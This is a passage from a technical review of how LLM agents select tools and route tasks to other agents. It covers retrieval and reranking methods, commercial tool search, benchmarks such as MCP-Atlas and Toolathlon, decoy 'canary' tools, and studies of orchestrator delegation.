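Search errors also made agents less successful. In one part of ToolBench, GPT-3.5 passed 62% of tasks with tools people had picked, but 50.6% with tools from a similarity search. Shi and colleagues reported that training the search models on more than 200,000 requests matched with tools improved agents' pass rates by 10 to 20%.

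ToolRet probably makes search look somewhat worse than it is. Because it combines many datasets, a tool from one may do the same job as a tool from another, but only the original tool is counted as correct. Shi and colleagues reply that similar tools often differ in ways that matter, such as whether a news search can filter by language. That is true of some pairs, but nobody checked how many of the tools marked wrong would have worked.

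### Reranking

Similarity search encodes the request and each tool separately, which can blur small differences between tools. A reranker scores the request and each tool's description together. This is too slow for a whole collection, so rerankers normally run only on the best results of a similarity search. On ToolRet, the best ready-made reranker raised completeness only from 32% to 34%, and another, MonoT5, lowered it to 28%.

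Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MagicSelector*, got much better results by training a reranker on its own mistakes. Their system, built at the phone maker Honor, works in four steps:

1. A model splits the request into separate tasks. "Cancel my meeting with Priya and book a table for Friday" becomes two searches.
2. A similarity search finds candidate tools for each task.
3. A reranker scores and sorts the candidates.
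4. A program cuts the list at a natural break. It looks for the biggest drop in score between neighbouring tools, and for the point where neighbouring descriptions most abruptly stop resembling each other. It uses whichever cut leaves the longer list.

After a first round of training, the researchers collected the wrong tools that the model had scored highest and trained it again with those as the wrong answers. In the meeting example, when Priya is the organiser, the wrong answer would be `delete_event` rather than an unrelated weather tool that the model would reject anyway.

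With lists of ten tools, MagicSelector reached 59.2% completeness on ToolRet, compared with 47.3% for the similarity model it started from. Nearly all of the gain came from training. Retraining the similarity search raised completeness to 53.7%, adding the reranker raised it to 58.9%, and splitting requests added only 0.3 points.

These figures aren't comparable with the 32% for NV-Embed-v1, because this version of ToolRet adds an instruction to every request. GPT-4o wrote the instructions to describe what the right tools do, so they give the search a substantial hint. NV-Embed-v1 scores 43% with these instructions. Real users don't supply such hints, and MagicSelector would presumably do worse without them.

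The flexible cut-off raised ToolRet completeness to 60.6%, but it did so by showing 12.4 tools on average instead of ten. The ToolBench result is more convincing because completeness rose from 87.3% to 89.4% with only 8.2 tools.

Requests that need tools of several kinds remain difficult. On Honor's own set of phone requests, MagicSelector found every necessary tool for 73% of single-message requests that needed tools from different categories, but only 55% in subject areas missing from its training. For requests that needed one tool, the figures were 100% and 95%. Chen and colleagues measured only the shortlists, so it isn't clear how many more tasks an agent would complete with them.

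### Filtering by the next step

A tool can be relevant to a request but not yet usable. For example, `delete_event` needs an event ID, so the assistant can't use it until another tool has looked up the meeting. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, propose showing only the tool that the next step requires.

Their method gives every tool a contract that lists the information it requires (*R*ᵢ) and the information or result it produces (*E*ᵢ). The state *s* is everything known so far. A tool can run when *s* includes all it requires (*R*ᵢ ⊆ *s*), and running it adds what it produces to the state (*s* ∪ *E*ᵢ). A program searches for the shortest sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, then shows the model only the first one. For "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM", the model first sees only `search_events`, which produces the event ID, and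 then only `update_event`.

Suresh Babu and Iyer compared this with other ways of choosing which tools to show. They tested four models on 102 invented tasks involving calendars, email and files, using 100 tools that returned simulated results.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 5,039 |
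| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 4,407 |
| Every tool that can run now | 5.7 | 65% | 4,354 |
| All tools in the shortest sequence | 1.9 | 99% | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool in it | 1 | 99% | 2,405 |

Both keyword shortlists did worse than the full tool list, and the shorter one did worst. In this test, leaving out a necessary tool did more harm than including all the unnecessary ones. The keyword search was crude, though, so a good similarity search might have done better than the full list.

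The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because when the model sees only one tool and has to call a tool, it cannot choose the wrong one. The planning program has already made the choice, using contracts and goals that the researchers supplied. Someone would have to write or infer such contracts for real MCP servers.

The program also needs to know the goal at the start. In the meeting example, the goal could be to delete an event or to decline an invitation, and the assistant finds out which only after looking up the organiser. If the program chose deletion before that lookup, it would never show the model `decline_invitation`. Suresh Babu and Iyer acknowledge that the method suits tasks with clearly identifiable steps, and suggest showing extra tools when the state is uncertain.

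The benefit also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of tasks with all 100 tools and 94% with the filter. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task either way, so the filter's main advantage for that model was reducing tokens per task from 24,858 to 1,819.

### Tool search in commercial products

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer tool search in their services. The model decides when to search and what for, so it can search again partway through a task. In Anthropic's version, released in November 2025, the developer marks most tools as deferred. At first, the only tool definitions in the context are those of a search tool and any tools the developer has not deferred. When the model searches, the service adds the full definitions of the matching tools, typically three to five.

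In Anthropic's example, tool search reduces the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Accuracy also improved in Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of MCP tools, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic didn't publish the tasks, so outsiders can't tell how typical they are. Anthropic expects little benefit for applications that have fewer than ten tools or use all their tools in every session.

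OpenAI introduced its version of tool search with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. On 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark, with 36 MCP servers connected, it cut token use by 47% compared with putting every function in the model's context, and accuracy didn't change, according to OpenAI figures reported by VentureBeat. The unchanged accuracy, the smaller gain for Opus 4.5 and the perfect score of Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that stronger models have less trouble with long lists, although the tests are too different for a firm conclusion. Tool search is still worthwhile for the tokens it saves, even where accuracy doesn't improve.

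Tool search adds a step before the call, which takes time, and it can miss the right tool. Anthropic's two searches look for text patterns or keywords in tools' names and descriptions. If the model searches for "calendar", it will find `delete_event`, described as "Removes an event from the calendar", but not `decline_invitation`, whose description doesn't mention a calendar. The model then has one plausible tool and no sign that a better one exists. Anthropic advises developers to keep the three to five most-used tools loaded and to tell the model what kinds of tools it can search for.

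Very large collections may be harder still. Gustin (2025) concluded in *We Threw 4,000 Tools at Anthropic's New Tool Search. Here's What Happened* that the search feature "might not be ready for prime time" at that scale. Gustin's company, Arcade, maintains thousands of tools for agents, so it has both experience with the subject and a commercial interest in it.

OpenAI's *Tool search* guide recommends grouping tools, ideally with fewer than ten functions per group. The model starts with only each group's name and description, then loads functions from the groups that seem relevant. If a deferred function isn't in a group, its name and description are still loaded at the start, so deferring it mostly saves loading its parameter schema. In OpenAI's newer Agents API, this kind of search applies automatically to tools from MCP servers if the model supports it.

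Grouping could prevent the error in the meeting example if the developer put `delete_event` and `decline_invitation` in the same calendar group. But a developer might reasonably put `decline_invitation` with the email tools, since it sends a reply. The model would then have to guess that cancelling a meeting could require an email tool. OpenAI's guide notes more generally that discovery "depends on finding the relevant tool".

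## How tool selection is tested, and how models score

Scoring a tool choice is easy when only one tool is right for the request. But many tasks can be done in several ways, and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) differ in which ways they accept. Some differences between published scores come from these rules rather than from the models.

### What counts as a right choice

Suppose again that Priya organised Thursday's meeting, so the assistant should look up the event and then call `decline_invitation`. A benchmark can compare these calls with a reference solution written in advance. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) does this by comparing syntax trees, which represent the structure of each call, according to *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026). *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares whole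 sets of calls, and counts a task as finished only if the model made exactly the calls in the reference solution, usually with the same arguments. This catches a wrong call to `delete_event`, but it would also fail an assistant that declined the invitation correctly after one extra, harmless lookup.

Another method is to run the tools and check the final state of the environment. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is more reliable than judging single calls without running them. In its benchmark, Toolathlon, a script for each task checks the result, so the agent can take any route. But this method misses a wrong tool choice if the script accepts the resulting state. For example, if a script checked only that Thursday's meeting was gone from the user's calendar, `delete_event` would pass even if it was the wrong tool.

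A benchmark can also label each request with a set of suitable tools and accept any of them. *AppSelectBench* (Chen, Solodko and colleagues, 2025) does this for desktop applications. Its sample label for a question about today's weather lists five acceptable answers, including two web browsers. The label for "Send an email to someone" lists only Outlook, so a model that chose a browser to use webmail would be marked wrong.

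Finally, a benchmark can score the answer the user receives instead of the tool calls. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) breaks each correct answer into separate factual claims, and a language model judges how many the agent's answer contains. This method suits questions better than actions, because a reply such as "I've cancelled your meeting with Priya" reads the same whichever tool the assistant used.

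### From single choices to long tasks

Early benchmarks mostly tested single choices or short tasks. MetaTool, from 2023, has 199 tools and 4,287 test cases in four parts. One part offers tools with overlapping functions, and another offers no suitable tool, so the model should choose none. A third tests choices that depend on the user's situation, and a fourth tests requests that need several tools.

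When Lee and colleagues ran MetaTool in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly among similar tools 75.6% of the time and, when no tool was suitable, recognised this 84.3% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini did better on similar tools (79.6%) but worse when none was suitable (76.3%), so a model that is better at telling tools apart isn't necessarily better at recognising when none is suitable.

RoTBench (2024) tests whether models can handle altered names. Reversing a name, for example, would turn `delete_event` into `tneve_eteled`. The benchmark has 105 cases, 568 tools and four levels of alteration. Even with the original names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right tool in only 83.3% of single-turn cases, and in 64.3% of cases with two earlier turns, such as a failed attempt with the wrong arguments.

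ToolBench, also from 2023, moved towards whole tasks by measuring whether the agent completes them. It draws on more than 16,000 real programming interfaces. BFCL began with single calls, but its third version added 800 tasks that take several turns, which it scores by the resulting state. Newer benchmarks focus even more on whole tasks. They also add distractors, which are tools the task doesn't need, to test whether the model can ignore them.

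| Benchmark | Tools offered per task | Best score | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 15 on average | 88.1% (Muse Spark 1.1) | Late 2026 |
| MCPAgentBench | 20 | 71.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | December 2025 |
| AppSelectBench | 100 applications | 64.4% (GPT-5) | December 2025 |
| Toolathlon | 70 on average | 38.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | October 2025 |

The table doesn't show which benchmark is hardest today, because the three lower scores are about a year old and models have improved a great deal since.

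### Matching a reference solution: MCPAgentBench

Liu, Liu and colleagues collected definitions of more than 20,000 MCP tools and built simulated versions of 141 of them. For each of 178 tasks, they gave the model the right tools mixed with distractors, some unrelated to the task and some easy to confuse with the right ones.

The eleven models averaged about 90% on everyday tasks that needed one tool, but about 35% on professional tasks that needed several. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97% on the everyday tasks and 40% on the professional ones.

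A single wrong call fails the whole task, so a model can fail most longer tasks even if most of its calls are right. A model that gets each call right 74% of the time will finish about 40% of three-call tasks (0.74³ ≈ 0.405). The score also combines the choice of tool with the choice of arguments, so some of these failures involved the right tool with the wrong arguments.

A stricter score, meant to measure efficiency, also requires the model to make calls in the right order, and at the same time where the reference solution does. On everyday tasks with two independent calls, GPT-5 made the right calls 74% of the time but scored zero on efficiency because it made them one after the other. This is a reasonable way to penalise slowness, but as a measure of tool selection it would badly underrate GPT-5.

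### Checking the result: Toolathlon

Toolathlon has 108 tasks involving 32 applications and 604 tools. In one, the agent has to find homework submissions in an email inbox, run each student's program, and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in the course software, using only the latest submission from anyone who sent several. Tasks like this took about 20 turns on average. The researchers give the agent only the servers it needs, but it sees every tool on them, between 28 and 128 in total, many of which are unnecessary for the task.

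Claude Sonnet 4.5's 38.6% success rate is an average over three attempts at each task. The model succeeded at least once on 51.9% of tasks but all three times on only 20.4%. Someone who relied on such an agent for the same job every week would care more about the 20.4%.

The results don't show how many failures began with a wrong choice of tool, but Li and colleagues counted calls to nonexistent tools and found few among the leading models. Every model had errors while running tools, for instance because of a bad argument, but models with more of these errors didn't have significantly lower success rates. An error message can help an agent correct itself, but most models still did worse in runs with tool-calling errors than in runs without them. Li and colleagues suspect that agents often failed because they stopped before looking at enough of the available information.

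### Scoring the answer: MCP-Atlas

MCP-Atlas comes from the data company Scale AI and has the most current scores. Its 1,000 tasks use 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing each task and avoided naming any server or tool in the request. For each task, the agent is offered 15 tools and needs about four of them on average. Each claim in the correct answer earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and the agent passes if it averages at least 0.75.

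In one task, the user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls and the date and location of the company's most engaging campaign. The agent needs one tool for finding papers and two for searching Notion, the note-taking program that holds the campaign data. The distractors include tools for Slack, website registrations and a stored knowledge graph. GLM-4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in the knowledge graph, which held information about a construction company. It then told the user it couldn't find the data. It scored 0.4 and failed, while GPT-5 searched Notion and passed.

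Errors like GLM-4.5's are fairly rare among the recorded failures. Bandi and colleagues tested 20 models and had a language model assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failed runs. Choosing a tool that couldn't do the job accounted for 9.0% of the failures, and using no tool for 10.5%. Together, these two forms of tool confusion accounted for about a fifth of failures, or about 7% of all 20,000 runs. Other tool problems, such as bad arguments, made up another 17%. The remaining 63% came from misunderstanding the task, stopping too early, or misreading or wrongly combining results the agent already had.

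The share of failures from each cause varies a lot between models. For Claude Opus 4.7, wrong tools caused 1.7% of failures, or about four of its 1,000 tasks. For o3 Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, 40.1% of failures involved no tool use, and it passed 44.5% of tasks. Its skill at mathematics and programming evidently didn't ensure that it would look things up.

These figures probably understate how often models chose wrongly. Bandi and colleagues diagnosed only failed runs, so they didn't count wrong calls in runs that passed. They also assigned each failure only one main cause. If an agent chose a poor tool, recovered, and then stopped too early, the wrong choice could go uncounted.

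### Is MCP-Atlas nearly solved?

As of late 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads Scale AI's live leaderboard with 88.1%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. Qwen3.8 and GLM 5.3 both score about 84%. The margins of error are around two percentage points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The leaderboard doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or any GPT-6 model.

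Scores have risen quickly, partly because the test changed. In an earlier version of the *MCP-Atlas* paper, summarised on Scale AI's page for the benchmark, the best models passed just over half of the tasks and failed mainly through poor tool use and misunderstanding. In April 2026, Scale AI introduced a better judge, allowed for temporary server errors and replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls. After these changes, the same Claude Opus 4.5 model scored 69.8%, up from 62.3%.

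Models are getting close to solving MCP-Atlas at its usual pass mark of 0.75. The last few points may be hard to interpret, because some of the reference claims are doubtful and the choice of judge can shift a model's score by two to five points. The pass mark also accepts some incomplete answers. The original Muse Spark passed 82.2% of tasks at 0.75, but 71.2% when Bandi and colleagues raised the mark to 0.90. A user who asked for both the date and the location of a campaign would probably prefer the stricter mark.

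In 2025, models had already nearly solved the everyday tasks on MCPAgentBench that need one tool. This result doesn't extend to tool selection in general, because both benchmarks give the model a short list that includes the right tools. Neither tests whether a search can find those tools in a large collection.

### Choosing between applications

AppSelectBench, from Microsoft, tests the earlier decision of which application to open. It covers 100 desktop applications in 12 categories and more than 100,000 requests. GPT-5 and human annotators compiled lists of small operations and combined them into tasks, and a language model turned the tasks into natural requests. To imitate how people talk, the software randomly left out some steps.

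GPT-5 chose an acceptable application 63.3% of the time on average across three ways of prompting it. A simple program that matched keywords, such as "slide" for PowerPoint, scored 56.0%, and random choice scored 1.6%. Descriptions of the applications raised GPT-5's score from 62.0% to 64.4%, and that of Microsoft's smaller Phi-4 from 50.4% to 58.1%. GPT-5 presumably gained less because it already had more knowledge of the applications.

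Across the models, 76.6% of errors involved an application from the wrong category, such as a cloud storage program for a task that needed the computer's own file manager. Chen, Solodko and colleagues conclude that systems might do better if they chose a category before choosing an application. That could help, but the figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because if the 12 categories were about equal in size, random wrong answers would fall outside the right category more than 90% of the time. Models therefore confuse applications within a category considerably more often than chance would predict.

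Some of the errors may also be harmless. Spotify is the only accepted answer to a request to find and play the song "Shape of You". YouTube could play it too, but choosing YouTube would count as an error, apparently one that crosses categories. Human reviewers judged 99.8% of the sampled labels correct, but they were asked whether the listed applications were appropriate and sufficient for the task, so their judgments don't rule out other suitable applications.

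AppSelectBench is therefore more useful for comparing models with one another, or with the keyword program, than for estimating how often a model would fail users, since all are scored against the same labels. GPT-5's score of 63%, for example, doesn't mean that it would fail 37% of users.

### Decoys that show why a choice went wrong

When a model chooses the wrong tool, a benchmark usually doesn't show why. In August 2026, Anand and Chattaraj proposed adding decoys, which they call canary tools, to the list of real tools. Each decoy is a copy of a real tool with one deliberate flaw, so a model that calls it has probably overlooked that flaw.

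The test uses 12 working tools for weather, mathematics, files, search and databases, with six decoys of each. The tools return invented but realistic results. In early trials with obvious placeholder results, the stronger models noticed that the data was fake and stopped, which made them look both safer and less capable than they were.

Eight models then attempted 120 tasks under three conditions: no decoys, decoy types that the researchers selected for each task, and all six decoy types. Each model attempted each task three times per condition, with the tools in a different order each time, for 8,640 runs in total. The table shows how often models called each type of decoy at least once in the second condition. The hosted models are Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

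| Decoy | Its flaw | Six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Advertises power the task doesn't need | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login its description doesn't mention | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Granularity trap | Handles only one case, such as one city's weather | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Semantic decoy | Has a similar name but returns old data | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
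| Temporal decoy | Has an outdated year or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Parameter trap | Requires a key the agent doesn't have | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

Almost every type of decoy misled the two small models. The hosted models mostly avoided decoys with a visible flaw but often chose tools that sounded more powerful. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, described as having "research-grade" accuracy, instead of `convert_units`.

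Whether that was a mistake is debatable. The advanced tool would have given the right answer if it had worked as described, and the model couldn't inspect its code to check. The login decoy poses a similar problem because its description omits what the model needs to know, although its name may give a hint. The other four are clearer errors because the model could have found the flaw by reading the tool's name, description or parameters.

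Anand and Chattaraj also calculated what share of each model's tool calls went to decoys, averaged over tasks. This share ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. More capable models generally did better, but there were exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.1%) had a slightly lower share than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.9%), and GPT-4.1 (31.1%) did worse than the small Qwen3-8B.

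Strong models might have avoided decoys only because the descriptions contained giveaway phrases, such as a statement that a tool returns cached data. To check this, the researchers made the phrases subtler and reran the tests. The average for the three most advanced models barely changed, from 7.9% to 7.5%. GPT-4.1 called the powerful-sounding decoys in 49.2% of tasks, down from 57.9%, probably because the original boastful wording had made it more likely to choose them.

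Adding all six types of decoy to every task usually made the hosted models less likely to call one, perhaps because having more alternatives led them to read the descriptions more carefully. But Qwen3-8B's share of decoy calls rose from 29.1% to 71.5%, as it called decoys repeatedly.

### Wrong choices that a task score hides

The same study shows that models with the same task score can differ widely in tool selection. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both completed 61% of the tasks with selected decoys, but GPT-4.1 sent 31.1% of its calls to decoys and Gemini only 4.9%. A language model graded the tasks by their outcome, regardless of which tools the agent used.

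Agents that called a decoy and then switched to a correct tool completed 52% of their tasks, while those that never switched completed 16%. These rates suggest that roughly a quarter of the runs with a decoy call succeeded. Because the tools returned invented data, success here means the agent carried out the task sensibly, though the facts in its answer could still have been wrong.

Wrong calls made some models less successful. With the selected decoys, success fell by 11 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 10 for Llama 3.1 8B compared with no decoys, while the two Claude models showed no significant change. These comparisons are better evidence of harm than the overall correlation between decoy calls and task success (−0.34), because weak models may call more decoys and fail more tasks for the same reason. The study is also fairly small, with 120 tasks that one author built from templates.

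The harm from a hidden error depends on the tool. An unnecessary call to `advanced_convert_units` does little damage. But if an assistant deletes Priya's meeting, notices the mistake and then sends a reply declining the meeting, a test of the final result might count this as a full success even if the deletion removed notes the user wanted to keep. Anand and Chattaraj suggest adding a few decoys to existing benchmarks, which would reveal some of these errors with little extra work. Developers could also keep the outcome score and separately count calls that made changes the task didn't require, which would catch harmful mistakes with real tools as well as decoys.

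## Tasks sent to the wrong agent, and how the error spreads

Choosing an agent is usually harder than choosing a tool. A tool tends to do one thing, so a sentence or two can describe it fairly well. An agent may handle every question a company department receives, but its description can mention only some of them. Choosing the wrong agent also tends to do more harm, because the agent may work on a misrouted task for a long time, and other agents may build on its output.

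### A problem that no description mentions

Trombino and colleagues give the example of an employee who writes to a company's assistant, "My badge doesn't work anymore, what should I do?" The orchestrator chooses between two agents based on their descriptions. The office management agent's description covers desks, monitors, seating, meeting rooms and office spaces, while the tech support agent's covers computer malfunctions, application errors and problems with company systems. In many companies, office management is responsible for badges, but neither description mentions badges or building access. The orchestrator therefore has to guess, and it will often pick tech support because "doesn't work" sounds like a malfunction.

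Adding badges to the office agent's description would help with badge requests, but the next employee may ask about a parking permit. To cover every possible question, the descriptions would have to contain nearly all the information the agents have, and the orchestrator would need all of that text in its context for every request. A company might want to keep some of that information within one department. Developers would also have to revise the descriptions whenever an agent's documents changed.

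Trombino and colleagues measured how much routing improves when agents have longer descriptions. They built seven agents for departments such as accounting, legal and human resources, each with its own AI-generated policy documents, and assembled 140 questions, 20 per agent. With generic descriptions of about 120 characters, an orchestrator built with Google's Agent Development Kit sent 43.6% of the questions to the right agent. With descriptions of about 1,000 characters that summarised each agent's actual documents, it sent 68.6% to the right agent but used three times as many input tokens.

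### Asking the agents

The remedy that Trombino and colleagues propose is to ask the agents themselves when the descriptions don't settle the matter. It works in five steps:

1. The orchestrator looks in a cache, a store of past routing decisions, for a similar request. If it finds one, it reuses the decision.
2. Otherwise, a model scores how well each agent's description fits the request. If the best score is above a threshold τ, that agent gets the task.
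3. If no score is high enough, the orchestrator asks all the agents at once whether they can help. Each one searches its own documents and replies with little more than yes or no, so it doesn't reveal what the documents contain.
4. If one agent says yes, it gets the task. If several do, the orchestrator may ask the user to choose. If none does, it reports that it found no capable agent.
5. The orchestrator stores the decision in the cache.

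For step 3, an agent with a collection of documents can use similarity search. It compares the request *q* with each passage *f*ᵢ and says yes if the closest match is close enough:

max sim(*q*, *f*ᵢ) ≥ θ

In the badge example, the office agent would find the company's badge policy and say yes, even though the agent's description doesn't mention badges.

| Descriptions | Agents asked? | Right agent | Input tokens | Time for the whole test |
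|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, generic | No | 43.6% | 103,022 | 106 seconds |
| Short, generic | Yes, if unsure | 87.1% | 240,089 | 567 seconds |
| Long, tailored | No | 68.6% | 309,382 | 97 seconds |
| Long, tailored | Yes, if unsure | 95.0% | 659,069 | 577 seconds |

Asking the agents improved accuracy far more than lengthening their descriptions did. Routing with short descriptions and questions to the agents was 18.5 percentage points more accurate than routing with long descriptions alone, and it used fewer input tokens. The main drawback was that routing took more than five times as long. Trombino and colleagues took these measurements without the cache, which should shorten routing when users repeat similar requests but can't help with new ones.

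The test suits the method rather well because every question had exactly one right agent, with the answer in that agent's documents, so a document search was likely to find it. The test had no questions that two agents could answer, or that none could. In the meeting example, the agent for hosted events and the agent for invitations might both say they can cancel a meeting. It would then be sensible for the orchestrator to ask the user, but it would be no closer to choosing an agent itself.

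The cache can also preserve mistakes. The published procedure stores the confident choices from step 2 as well as choices an agent has confirmed. If the model is confidently wrong about one badge question, similar questions will also go to the wrong agent until the entry expires or the system removes it. When an agent's knowledge changes, the system deletes every stored decision that is similar enough to the changed topic. A strict threshold, such as a similarity of 0.95, leaves some outdated decisions in place, while a loose one, such as 0.7, deletes some good decisions. The method also relies on agents to report their abilities honestly, which an outside agent competing for work may not do.

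### Reading the task or only its labels

A router can also fail to use information it has. Many systems route by fixed rules that look for keywords or flags attached to a task. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with routers that read the task's description. The test has 26 cases and four possible routes: calling a tool directly, running code, splitting the task up, or reasoning without tools. The flags fit the task in 16 cases. In the other 10, they are missing or misleading, but the description makes the intent clear.

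| Router | Flags fit (16 cases) | Flags missing or misleading (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same route | 25% | 20% |
| Keywords and flags | 100% | 0% |
| Word comparison | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The 0% doesn't show how often such rules fail in practice, because the researchers designed the ten cases to defeat them. The result for the word comparison is more informative. It handled every misleading case without a language model, just by comparing the words of the description with a fixed sample text for each route. It seems a developer whose rules ignore the description could fix much of the problem with little effort.

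This is a very small test, and Chen, Gu and colleagues labelled the right answers themselves. It also concerns kinds of action rather than agents. These routers might not do better with the badge request, which is clear, because the missing information is who handles badges.

### Delegating too much or too little

Before choosing a sub-agent, an orchestrator has to decide whether to use one. Sub-agents can work in parallel, and each has its own context, so a long search doesn't fill up the orchestrator's context. But every delegation uses tokens and can lead to misunderstanding.

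*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) tests how well models make this decision. It adapts 166 office tasks from Toolathlon-Gym, which covers the same kinds of work as Toolathlon, and provides a reference plan for each. A plan specifies when to start sub-agents, what types to use and what each should do. Under these plans, the orchestrator should delegate in 89 tasks and do the other 77 alone.

Let *N* be the set of tasks that warrant delegation, *A* the set that the orchestrator should do alone, and *D* the set in which it actually used a sub-agent. Then

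under-delegation rate = |*N* \ *D*| / |*N*|

over-delegation rate = |*A* ∩ *D*| / |*A*|

where *N* \ *D* contains the tasks in *N* but not in *D*, *A* ∩ *D* contains those in both *A* and *D*, and the bars give the number of tasks in a set.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, delegated to sub-agents in 154 of 166 tasks. It failed to delegate in only 7 of the 89 tasks that warranted it, an under-delegation rate of about 8%, but it delegated in 72 of the 77 that didn't, an over-delegation rate of 93.5%. Always delegating would have resulted in 77 wrong decisions, two fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol made.

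| Model and type of sub-agent | Missed delegations (of 89) | Needless delegations (of 77) | Wrong decisions (of 166) | Hit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, specialised | 7 | 72 | 79 | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, specialised | 35 | 23 | 58 | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.3, specialised | 8 | 50 | 58 | 51.1% |
| Kimi K3, specialised | 45 | 13 | 58 | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, specialised | 15 | 44 | 59 | 47.4% |
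| DeepSeek V4 Flash, general | 47 | 7 | 54 | 27.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 made the same number of wrong decisions about delegation, but the mix of needless and missed delegations differed widely. GLM-5.3 delegated readily and seldom missed a case that warranted it, while Kimi K3 delegated reluctantly and missed half of those cases. The models seem to differ more in how willing they are to delegate than in how well they can tell which tasks call for it.

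The hit score in the last column measures whether the orchestrator delegated the right pieces of work. For each task, let *G* be the number of pieces in the reference plan, *E* the number that the orchestrator delegated, and *m* the number that match one to one. Adding these up over the tasks gives

precision *P* = Σ*m* / Σ*E*

recall *R* = Σ*m* / Σ*G*

hit score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a plan has three pieces and the orchestrator delegates five, of which two match, precision is 40%, recall is 67% and the hit score is 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best recall of the eight models tested, at 66.7%, but its precision was 29.6%, so about seven in ten of the pieces it delegated weren't in the plans. GLM-5.3 had the best hit score, with a precision of 46.4% and a recall of 56.9%, but more than half of the pieces it delegated still had no match.

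The hit score is a limited measure of misrouting. A model labels each piece by the kind of work involved, such as searching for papers or editing a spreadsheet, and the score compares these labels instead of the sub-agents' names. An orchestrator could therefore get credit for delegating spreadsheet work even if it chose an unsuitable specialist.

### Specialised and general sub-agents

Ding and colleagues also tested how the choice of sub-agents affects delegation. In the general version, DeepSeek V4 Flash could call a planner, an explorer that could only read, and a coder that could also make changes. In the specialised version, six sub-agents with narrower jobs, including a financial market analyst and a builder of office reports, replaced the explorer and the coder.

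Ding and colleagues conclude that specialised sub-agents are the best practical choice, since they raised the hit score from 27.1% to 47.4%. The improvement came from delegating much more. Recall tripled from 18.8% to 56.2%, while precision fell from 48.0% to 41.0%. The number of wrong decisions about whether to delegate rose slightly, from 54 to 59. Narrow descriptions probably make a sub-agent's purpose clearer, which also makes the orchestrator more likely to delegate tasks it could handle alone.

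Requiring the orchestrator to consult the general planner first had a similar effect. The orchestrator missed only 14 of the 89 warranted delegations but delegated needlessly in 47 of the other 77 tasks.

### Whether the reference plans are right

All of these scores measure agreement with Ding and colleagues' view of good delegation. They designed the plans to run as much work as possible in parallel and to keep long searches out of the orchestrator's context. A developer who cared mainly about cost might write different plans.

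In one of their own experiments, they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the reference plans and told it to follow them, which raised its hit score to 92.5%. On the tasks it delegated, its success rate was about the same as when a single agent worked alone. On the tasks it solved, it needed about 13% fewer sequential steps, but their published cost index implies that it cost about 3.2 times as much. Following the plans therefore saves some time but costs much more, so skipping some of the delegations they call "missed" may have been sensible.

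The hit score also doesn't predict well whether delegation improves results. On the tasks it delegated, Kimi K3's success rate was about 29% higher than when it worked alone, although its hit score was only 34.1%. GLM-5.3, which had the best hit score, gained about 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell by about a quarter and Claude Sonnet 5's by about 15%. The set-up may explain some of these differences. The experiments ran in Kimi Code, which is made by Kimi K3's developer, and used each model's default reasoning setting, which was the maximum for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 but medium for GPT-5.6 Sol.

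Across the eight models, the version with specialised sub-agents succeeded in 130 cases where the single agent failed, and failed in 124 where the single agent succeeded. Ding and colleagues trace more than half of those 124 failures to a sub-agent's mistake that carried over into the final result. In another 495 cases, both versions succeeded, but the one with sub-agents was cheaper or needed fewer steps. However, the orchestrator didn't use a sub-agent in 305 of the 625 cases that favoured the sub-agent version, so those gains may have come from the different instructions or from chance.

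### Agents that don't ask for help

The orchestrators in *MS-Eval* had instructions on when to delegate, with examples. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) found that agents may behave very differently without such instructions. The study examined more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private documents. Agents could exchange messages, and a directory listed the other agents and their abilities.

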